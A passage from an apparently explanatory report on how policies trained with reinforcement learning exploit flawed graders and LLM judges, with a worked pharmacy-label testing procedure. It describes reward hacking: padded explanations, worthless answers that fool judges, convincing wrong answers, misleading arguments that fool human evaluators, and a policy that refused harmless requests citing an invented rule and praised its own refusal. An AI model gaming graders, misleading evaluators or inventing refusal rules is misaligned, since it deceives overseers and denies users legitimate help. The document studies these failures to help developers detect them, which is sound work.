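| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency grader has a weakness, because an explanation that cites everything is always sufficient. In the first run, its score on new requests ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the policy had learned to pad its explanations with features that didn't matter. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55, but the grader gave it the maximum score. The padded explanations cited more features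 in slightly fewer words than before, so a check on length would have missed the change. The recall-only grader also led to padding.

The outcome-only grader failed differently. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got the same score, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Razin and colleagues describe this low-variance problem. The noisy reader made training less effective, and raising its misreading rate from 5% to 30% lowered the final true reward from 0.821 to 0.641.

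The outdated rules, the coarse categories and the LLM judge did little or no harm. They often gave explanations the wrong score but usually ranked them correctly, and GRPO learns from comparisons within a group. However, one of the two runs with coarse categories ended 0.065 below the average of the exact runs, slightly outside the 0.05 margin the researchers had set for calling a grader harmless.

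The LLM judge also shows that the average gap between a grader's scores and the true scores depends on which outputs a team tests. The judge gave the starting policy's explanations an average of 0.884, against a true average of 0.731, so the researchers informally expected trouble. On the prepared explanations, it scored slightly too low. Training against the judge went well, and its low selection error was a better guide to that outcome than its high scores for the policy's explanations, though this was a single run.

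### Which of these results held up

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic graders do more damage than pessimistic ones with the same selection error. In the table, the sufficiency grader and the noisy reader have similar selection errors and similar final true rewards. The difference in damage appears only after correcting for steps that taught the policy nothing, which made up about a third to a half of the sufficiency runs and none of the noisy ones. With that correction, the optimistic graders did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy. The researchers measured these selection errors after the original runs had finished, so the fit describes those runs but did not predict them.

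They then rewrote the training program in another framework and ran it with two models and several settings. In all ten comparisons, training against the sufficiency grader produced a lower true reward than training against the exact grader, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. The policies padded their outputs every time. Here the difference between optimistic and pessimistic graders was clear without any correction. In one matched set of runs, the sufficiency grader lowered the true reward by 0.083, while the 15% noisy reader lowered it by 0.018.

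The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency grader averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the model's numerical precision and the number of parameters they trained, but none accounted for the difference. A team can therefore use selection error to decide which of two graders is riskier, but not to forecast how much quality the model will lose. A weaker model padded its explanations but lost almost no true reward by doing so. The researchers predicted clear damage if that model had more fine-tuning before RL, and the damage did rise, from 0.017 to 0.087.

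In the same tests on 14 sets of real, public access rules, the outcome-only grader again ranked at about chance and the sufficiency grader was again optimistic. Training on those rules showed no clear damage from any grader, but the task was so easy that most steps taught the policy nothing. A model that had learned to pad on the artificial rules kept padding when it explained decisions under the real ones. It cited nearly every feature and got the highest overall score in the comparison, because the scoring formula happened to reward citing everything in these cases.

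### Exposure

A flaw matters in training only if the grader accepts it and the policy writes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in one number:

exposure = share of outputs that contain the flaw × FPR for that flaw

The first factor is the policy's *propensity* to produce the flaw. Multiplying exposure by the number of outputs per training step gives the expected number of times the grader rewards the flaw in each step.

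Suppose a policy writes 256 outputs per step. In 2% of them, it shows no working and claims that "the answer is correct, according to my advanced algorithms", and the judge accepts this 61% of the time. This claim yields about 3.1 rewards per step on average (256 × 0.02 × 0.61). In 0.5% of outputs, the policy appeals vaguely to unnamed theorems, and the judge accepts this 90% of the time, yielding about 1.2 rewards per step (256 × 0.005 × 0.90). A test of the judge alone would rank the appeal to theorems as the bigger danger. These figures are close to those in two of the study's runs, and in both the policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim first.

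The study used mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A language model judged each answer by comparing it with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Earlier research had shown that these judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 kinds of worthless answer.

The starting policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses. So the researchers planted the patterns by replacing some of the model's own correct answers with worthless ones that fitted the patterns, then fine-tuning the model on the mixture. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three starting models so that every pattern appeared at all three. This separated the effect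 of how often a model initially wrote a pattern from the effect of the judge, whose false positive rate for each pattern stayed the same.

They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers that used it and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest FPR in six and the highest propensity in two. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

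FPR was still informative. The researchers calculated how often each measure would rank an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974, FPR 0.937 and propensity 0.847 in the 24 main runs. The judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, worse than chance. In the clearest example, the policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the model it came from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

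In the original 36 runs, the planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples for most of the starting models, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure gave a different prediction from either FPR or propensity, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six tests.

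These results come from one small policy and a list of known tricks, none of which resembles a plausible error. A policy may already make plausible errors often, such as swapping a dose or using the wrong verb, so they would not need to be planted. Exposure should apply to these errors for the same reason, but this study didn't test them.

### Why only hard problems were affected

In the study, exploitation occurred only on problems that the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It never occurred on problems the model had solved five to seven times, even though the judges accepted the planted patterns equally often in both groups.

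GRPO's advantage formula explains much of this. If the grader accepts a share q of the outputs in a group, each accepted output gets an advantage of about √((1 − q) / q). On the hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of outputs early in training, so a worthless answer that passed was often one of very few in its group to earn any reward, and its advantage was about 2. On the easy problems, the judges accepted about 65% of outputs, which made the advantage about 0.7.

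A flaw also has to pass more often than the policy's average output if it is to gain ground. One with an FPR of 0.61 clears that bar easily when average acceptance is 20%, and fails to clear it at 65%. Lyu and colleagues built this into a second score:

propensity × (FPR − average acceptance) / √(average acceptance × (1 − average acceptance))

It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure, at 0.993, mainly because it ranked patterns on easy problems low. It also helps to explain a wrong prediction in one extra run, where exposure favoured a fake system message that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of ordinary outputs, so the message had almost no advantage and never spread.

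The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference. Still, developers who choose prompts that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time will have both kinds in the same training set, so they should calculate average acceptance separately for each.

### A procedure for the pharmacy

These results suggest a test the pharmacy can run in a few days, starting from its list of what the assistant can and can't perceive.

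The pharmacy first collects labels that fluent pharmacists have approved. For each property in the inventory, it makes copies with only that property damaged, such as a wrong verb, swapped numbers, or a missing food instruction. The damaged labels should remain fluent and about the same length, or the assistant may reject them for an unrelated reason. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, recommends testing failures that make sense as a whole, such as performing the right action on the wrong object. The pharmacy also needs correct labels that are worded differently, to measure how often the assistant rejects good work. The same method works for code, using subtly wrong programs as the damaged outputs. It can also compare one grader across several languages by damaging the same answers in each.

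Surface features need a slightly different test. The pharmacy adds a reassuring sentence to both good and damaged labels and checks whether the grader accepts more of them. If it does, the pharmacists make a rough check of conditional advantage by comparing the quality of the starting policy's labels that contain such a sentence with the quality of its other labels.

The assistant then grades everything under training conditions, with the same instructions, the same three minutes and no hint that this is a test. The pharmacy calculates an FPR for each property. With 100 damaged labels per property, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, and a property with no wrong acceptances could still have a true FPR of about 3%. If the grader compares pairs or gives numerical scores, the pharmacy measures selection error instead.

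Next, the pharmacy samples the starting policy on the labels it will use in training, and the pharmacists record the errors. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples from each starting model on each set of problems and counted the patterns automatically. The pharmacists might manage only 400. An error that appears four times in 400 labels could have a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.5%, so the pharmacy should treat errors with similar counts as tied. The pharmacists should also note any errors the grader accepted that the inventory had missed.

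The results might look like this for a step of 256 outputs, with invented figures:

| Error | Propensity | FPR | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb | 6% | 0.90 | 13.8 |
| Food instruction missing | 10% | 0.30 | 7.7 |
| Numbers swapped | 3% | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Interval missing | 5% | 0 | 0 |

If the other 76% of labels are right and the assistant accepts 95% of those, it accepts about 81% of all labels. The wrong verb is the only error that passes more often than that, so it is the most likely to spread. Labels missing the food instruction earn many rewards but should become rarer, because they pass less often than average. Correct labels gain even more than those with the wrong verb, so the wrong verb may eventually become rarer too, as long as the policy can learn the right one.

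The pharmacy should fix the top error and then repeat the ranking, because the policy may exploit another flaw once the first is blocked. Lyu and colleagues reran four of their experiments with one pattern blocked. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy exploited another pattern.

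A short trial run can then show how often all eight labels for a prompt get the same score. If this happens on most prompts, the grader's scores will provide little training signal, however well the grader did in the other tests.

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so a flaw with low exposure can still become a problem later in the run. In three of the six two-pattern tests, the flaw with lower exposure later replaced the first one. It had a higher FPR, and it began to spread once outputs with the first flaw made up most of each group. The pharmacy should keep watching errors with a high FPR, even if they are rare at the start, and sample the policy again as training proceeds.

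## What a model learns from a grader that judges by appearance

The tricks in Lyu and colleagues' tests were worthless answers that any attentive reader would reject. A wrong answer with sensible working and a believable result is much harder to catch, especially for a reference-free judge, which grades without seeing the correct answer. Such judges are convenient to study because researchers can swap one for another, keep everything else the same, and check the outputs against the correct answers themselves.

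### Convincing errors in school arithmetic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, as both policy and judge. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and then judged them. Zhou then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same problem, to make the accepted answers more likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the results, on 1,319 problems outside the training set.

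The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8% during training, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The final gap between approval and accuracy was 73.5 percentage points, out of a possible maximum of about 80 at that accuracy. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

After training, the policy made about as many errors as before, but the errors were more convincing. On a subset of 128 problems, Zhou used the untrained model as a fixed judge. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones and cleanly laid out, so a check on length or layout would have missed their faulty arithmetic.

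A control run shows that the judge's scores caused the gap between acceptance and accuracy to widen. Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap hardly changed. In the matching run with the judge's scores, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

The experiment's main limitation is that Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, by making the policy reply in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. When the policy could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and training led to a gap of only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the policy started at 89%, and the judge's acceptance rate never exceeded the policy's accuracy.

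The finding therefore applies to policies that are often wrong, and policies are also often wrong on hard tasks without any artificial limit. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write programs with full reasoning, and about 27% of them passed hidden tests. Picking the judge's highest-rated program out of 16 raised the gap from 20 points to 59 but raised the pass rate only to 29%. Selection alone produced this effect, without any training.

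Zhou repeated the arithmetic experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise. The three runs where it rose also produced longer outputs, unlike the Qwen runs, so length is not a dependable warning sign.

### Adding more judges

A policy trained against its own verdicts might have learned only the quirks of one model. To test this, Zhou gave the same answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run.

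| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including the judges that had played no part in it. A panel of models from three companies, which accepted an answer only if all three did, still let through 55% of wrong answers in the run shown and an average of 65% over three runs. In the run shown, the panel was barely stricter than the Llama judge alone. If the three models had made their mistakes independently, they would all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers.

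Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises, then so is any voting rule in which an extra vote can only help the answer, such as unanimity, a majority or an average. Adding judges makes acceptance harder, but a policy can still gain it by making its answers look more plausible. On 117 problems, none of the three judges accepted the policy's answer before training, and all three accepted its wrong answer after training.

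Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. A policy that has to satisfy several judges at once seems to learn errors that convince judges in general.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge accepted most wrong answers despite instructions to solve each problem independently. Even with a firmer prompt to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer first, and counted a candidate as accepted only if its answer matched the judge's. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the prompt still included the candidate's answer. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the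 judge's own errors*, calls this commit-first judging.

A judge that works out its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate (FPR) can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so as an independent judge its FPR would have been at most 7%. Its FPR was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the answer it was judging must have influenced its working.

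The same idea also works as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play runs with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The stricter reward prevented the false improvement, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat.

Gozel tested the method on small programming tasks and found that it depends on the judge getting the task right. One model wrote batches of eight programs for twelve rounds, and the best two from each round served as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

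One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. With ordinary judging, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second scored well but failed. The winning program also merged ranges such as 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge identified the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, no program in either run scored well but failed.

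On a second task, reading durations from text, the count rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it. In one run, the programs ended up exactly as accurate as the judge's answer.

Gozel also had each judge attempt each task three times, which cost pennies. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the range task only once, so its correct committed answer in the main runs may have been partly luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it every time, and with ordinary judging it let through only 4 bad programs in 96. Neither model solved the duration task. The evidence is limited to two runs on each of a few small tasks, but it suggests checking whether a judge can do the specific task before relying on it, whatever its general reputation.

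Few developers use commit-first judging by default. Gozel examined 24 judge templates from eight widely used evaluation tools and found none that used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem while it could already see the candidate, which is close to the firmer prompt that failed in Zhou's test.

The method also works only when answers are easy to compare. The pharmacy assistant could write a Tigrinya label before reading the model's, but two correct translations may use different words. Deciding whether they mean the same thing takes knowledge that the assistant lacks.

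### Judge ability or the gap between judge and policy?

A judge that has to be able to do the task may also have to be much better at it than the policy. According to the gap account, reward hacking gets worse as the policy's ability approaches or passes the judge's. The alternative is that only the judge's own ability matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared the two accounts using GSM8K problems and GRPO.

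Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges whose weights stayed fixed. Four judges trained both policies, three trained only the smaller policy, and one trained only the larger, making 12 pairings with two to four runs each. The reward came from the probability the judge assigned to "Yes" when asked if the final answer was correct.

Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. This is one minus the selection error for such pairs, so a higher AUC is better. The depth of hacking is the judge's loss of resistance to wrong answers:

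depth = (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

For example, a judge whose FPR rises from 16% to 47% has a depth of 0.31 / 0.84, or about 0.37. Wang averaged the depth over steps 101 to 150, by which point it had usually levelled off. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before training.

| Judge | AUC | FPR before | FPR, steps 101–150 | Depth | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
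|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |

Better judges were harder to exploit. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges did better within each model family, but size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with seven or eight billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. The weakest judges trained the policy to get most problems wrong.

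Wang chose two comparisons of hacking speed in advance. The gap measure was logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The gap was 2.40 for the small policy with the 3B Qwen judge and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7B Qwen judge. By the gap account, the first pairing should have taken at least as long to reach a depth of 0.5, but it took about 26 steps and the second took 90. In the other comparison, the wider-gap pairing also reached that depth sooner, by a factor of about 1.9.

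These comparisons count against the gap account but aren't conclusive. For a given policy, the gap is the judge's logit AUC minus a constant, and there were only two policies, so the two measures mostly rise and fall together. The correlation with depth was −0.69 for AUC and −0.30 for the gap, but the interval for the difference between them runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Telling the two apart would require more policies of different ability. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, and the exception was about as good at the problems as the policy it trained. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy, which is where the gap account matters most.

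### When training against a judge does help

No pairing in Wang's study raised average accuracy on test problems by more than four points at any stage, a change too small to distinguish from noise. To test whether the judges caused this, Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so it could have learned from a better grader. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could have been chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges alone.

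Accuracy looked better on the training samples. For the smaller policy with the 7B Qwen judge, it rose from 23% to 47%. During training, a policy picks each word at random according to its probabilities, whereas in Wang's tests it always picked the most likely word. In the four improving pairings that Wang checked, training had mostly made the random samples agree with the answers the policy already favoured. This also happened early in training when the reward was based on correct answers, so it isn't a sign of hacking. But a developer could easily mistake it for learning.

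Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a clear success with a reference-free judge, which graded answers without an answer key. They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters using a judge with about 27 billion. They adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers, so that answers it scored at 0.8 would be right about 80% of the time. After 100 steps of GRPO, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points. There was no sign that the policy exploited the judge during the run.

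The judge is a product of the researchers' own company, and 100 training steps can't rule out trouble later in training. The result still fits with the others. The judge was much larger than the policy, and the policy was already right on most problems, which left less room for convincing errors. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right when only 17% were. The policy still improved, reaching 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key as the grader, a difference that could be due to chance.

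### Judges that reason before scoring

Essays, advice and creative writing have no answer key. Developers often hope that a judge that reasons at length before scoring will be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a broad mix of user requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

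Every policy trained with a judge that scored outputs without reasoning first ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the reward hacking. When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold-standard scores kept rising, so the training appeared to succeed.

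One such policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, learned to deceive both judges. In all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected, it refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added text praising the refusal. The gold-standard judge kept giving high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this pattern. The same strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. In creative writing, the policy beat the benchmark's reference model about 90% of the time, which placed it above several leading models of the period.

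Even a gold-standard judge can be wrong. If nobody had read the outputs, this experiment would have seemed to show that reasoning judges solve the problem. The reasoning judges had learned from the large model's reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without giving them that reasoning to imitate. Policies trained against those judges scored well with them but badly with the gold-standard judge, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking.

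Agreement with the gold-standard judge, measured before training, did not predict any of this. The 4B judge that had imitated the large model's reasoning scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement, and the one that hadn't scored 85.1, but the outcomes were completely different. Policies also hacked a 14B judge that gave scores immediately, using a checklist the large model had written for each request. Its agreement was 89.7, slightly higher than that of the best reasoning judge.

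The gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies learned the strategy late and then exploited it, rather than gradually making more use of one they already had. A short trial run would not have revealed it.

### Habits about kinds of question

A grader's mistakes on training prompts matter most if they affect what the policy does on other prompts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs on short factual questions. The policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, could answer or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time.

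Policies mostly memorised particular wrong answers that their judge had rewarded, and did not learn a general way to get wrong answers past that judge. On training questions, the judge that trained a policy accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

The form of an answer spread much further. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The change in form sometimes improved accuracy. When one judge led Llama to answer in full sentences, it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

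A policy can also learn a judge's doubts about a whole category of answers. At the usual threshold, a judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to say "I don't know". The researchers therefore made the judges stricter, until they accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, then accepted an answer only if it gave it about a 98% probability of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%.

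The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states. Llama had answered 187 of these correctly before training, and it now refused to answer 98% of those. It refused only about 1% of the questions about present-day capitals that it had answered correctly before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused, so training had not removed the knowledge.

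General strictness caused some of these refusals. Llama policies that received random rejections, often enough to make them abstain at the same rate, refused about half of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, the researchers built a fixed grader that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, one that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the grader's verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals that it knew when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all.

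The overall abstention rate did not reveal the problem. On ordinary test questions, Llama abstained 8% of the time when the grader accepted the twelve answers and 6% when it rejected them. Using a panel of judges didn't help either, because the judges had similar doubts. Policies trained on the majority vote of five strict judges refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

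A policy can also be stricter than its judge. A judge that was only somewhat more doubtful about one kind of question produced a policy that avoided those questions almost entirely. At the strict setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the questions about former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge.

Yue and Vance found a simple alternative to a judge for this task. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy and used the most common one as the answer key if it appeared at least 20 times. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of policy and question set, this method did about as well as the real answer key, and the policies refused to answer on only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they had known. The method fell 3.4 points short in one combination, where the policy was often confidently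 wrong.

This seems to conflict with Zhou's result, since a model supplies its own reward in both cases, but the judgments are made at different times. Zhou's judge evaluated a finished answer while looking at it. The voting method fixed the model's answer before training began, so later outputs could not change it. This makes it similar to commit-first judging, and it has the same weakness of rewarding the model's consistent errors.

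In these experiments, a penalty kept the policies close to their starting point. Without it, many more answers to new questions changed. The experiments cover short factual answers, and the researchers did not establish whether the same habits form in longer writing.

### Surface features, plausible errors and category habits

Yue and Vance put different grader errors on a common scale by dividing each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means the effect did not carry over to new questions, and 1 means it was just as strong on them.

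| What the grader got wrong | Carry-over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary fixed rule | 0.01 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Accepted wrong answers that all the judges accepted | 0.26 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected right answers on certain kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

*Surface features* spread easily because a policy can add them to almost any output. In the pharmacy's case, the surface feature would be the reassuring sentence on every label. The invented rules and self-praise in Liu and colleagues' experiment were more elaborate, but they spread in the same way because one template worked for every request. A person who reads a batch of outputs together can usually spot surface features easily.

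The evidence is mixed on whether *plausible errors* spread. In Yue and Vance's study they hardly did, but Zhou's and Wang's policies made convincing errors on problems they had not seen in training. This is probably because a wrong capital affects only questions about one country, while a wrong way of setting up a sum can apply to many problems. Wang examined 220 wrong answers that judges had accepted. In 127 of them the first mistake was in the setup, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, and in only 54 was it a slip in arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a mistranslated drug name might stay on one label, but the wrong verb for "swallow" could appear on every label for tablets.

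Training can make errors of this kind more common without creating them. In one of Wang's examples, the untrained policy already wrote short, fluent, wrong solutions to a problem, and the judge accepted one of them. Yue and Vance measured the effect directly with a grader that rewarded an arbitrary set of wrong answers. Among wrong answers that the untrained Qwen policy gave in 2 to 7 of 32 samples, 26% became its final answer if the grader rewarded them, compared with 0.5% if it didn't. Studies of code find similar selection among existing errors. Zhou's accepted errors may also include new ones, since many replaced answers that had convinced no judge.

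*Category habits* come from right answers that the grader rejects, so a low false-positive rate doesn't prevent them. Suppose the pharmacy lets its model mark a label "refer to pharmacist", and the assistant, who doesn't know the Tigrinya words for inhaler parts, rejects most correct inhaler labels. The model could learn to refer all inhaler labels instead of translating them. The labels it still translated might all be correct, and its accuracy might even rise. The pharmacy would notice only if it counted referrals separately for each type of medicine. Before training, it could anticipate the problem by measuring the assistant's false-negative rate for each type.

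## The experiment on human evaluators and its failed replication

The graders in those experiments were language models. Testing whether training also produces errors that fool people requires paying people to read the outputs. The best-known study to do so is by Wen and colleagues, who used 150 hours of human evaluation and presented their work at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

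Wen and colleagues looked for an effect they named *U-Sophistry*, short for unintended sophistry, in which ordinary training makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, without its developers intending it. Most earlier studies of misleading models produced the behaviour on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive or by training it on flawed code. Wen and colleagues call that *I-Sophistry*, for intended. Experiments on models built to mislead can't show that the problem arises by itself, so the value of this study depends on how ordinary the training was.

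### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a random guess would be right half the time. The policy chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

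The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. For each problem, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the supplied tests. There were about 34 tests per problem on average.

Both policies were open models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first learned to imitate human-written answers and then trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. Wen and colleagues used three training rewards:

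- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from human verdicts on answers and their arguments.
- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.
- For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming reward imitates how evaluators test programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Results on the full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49, so the two-test reward predicted human approval better than correctness did.

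### How people judged the outputs

For QuALITY, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Few adults can read 4,000 words in that time, so the evaluators had to skim or search. For APPS, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs.

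The researchers first ran a trial round and dropped evaluators who agreed with everything or were careless. The remaining evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and never saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance.

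Wen and colleagues compared false positive rates (FPRs) only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF. Otherwise the FPR could have risen just because training had removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. The comparison is especially well controlled on QuALITY, where each question has two options. A policy that is wrong both times has chosen the same wrong answer, and only its argument for that answer has changed.

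| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy widened by 11.2 points. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

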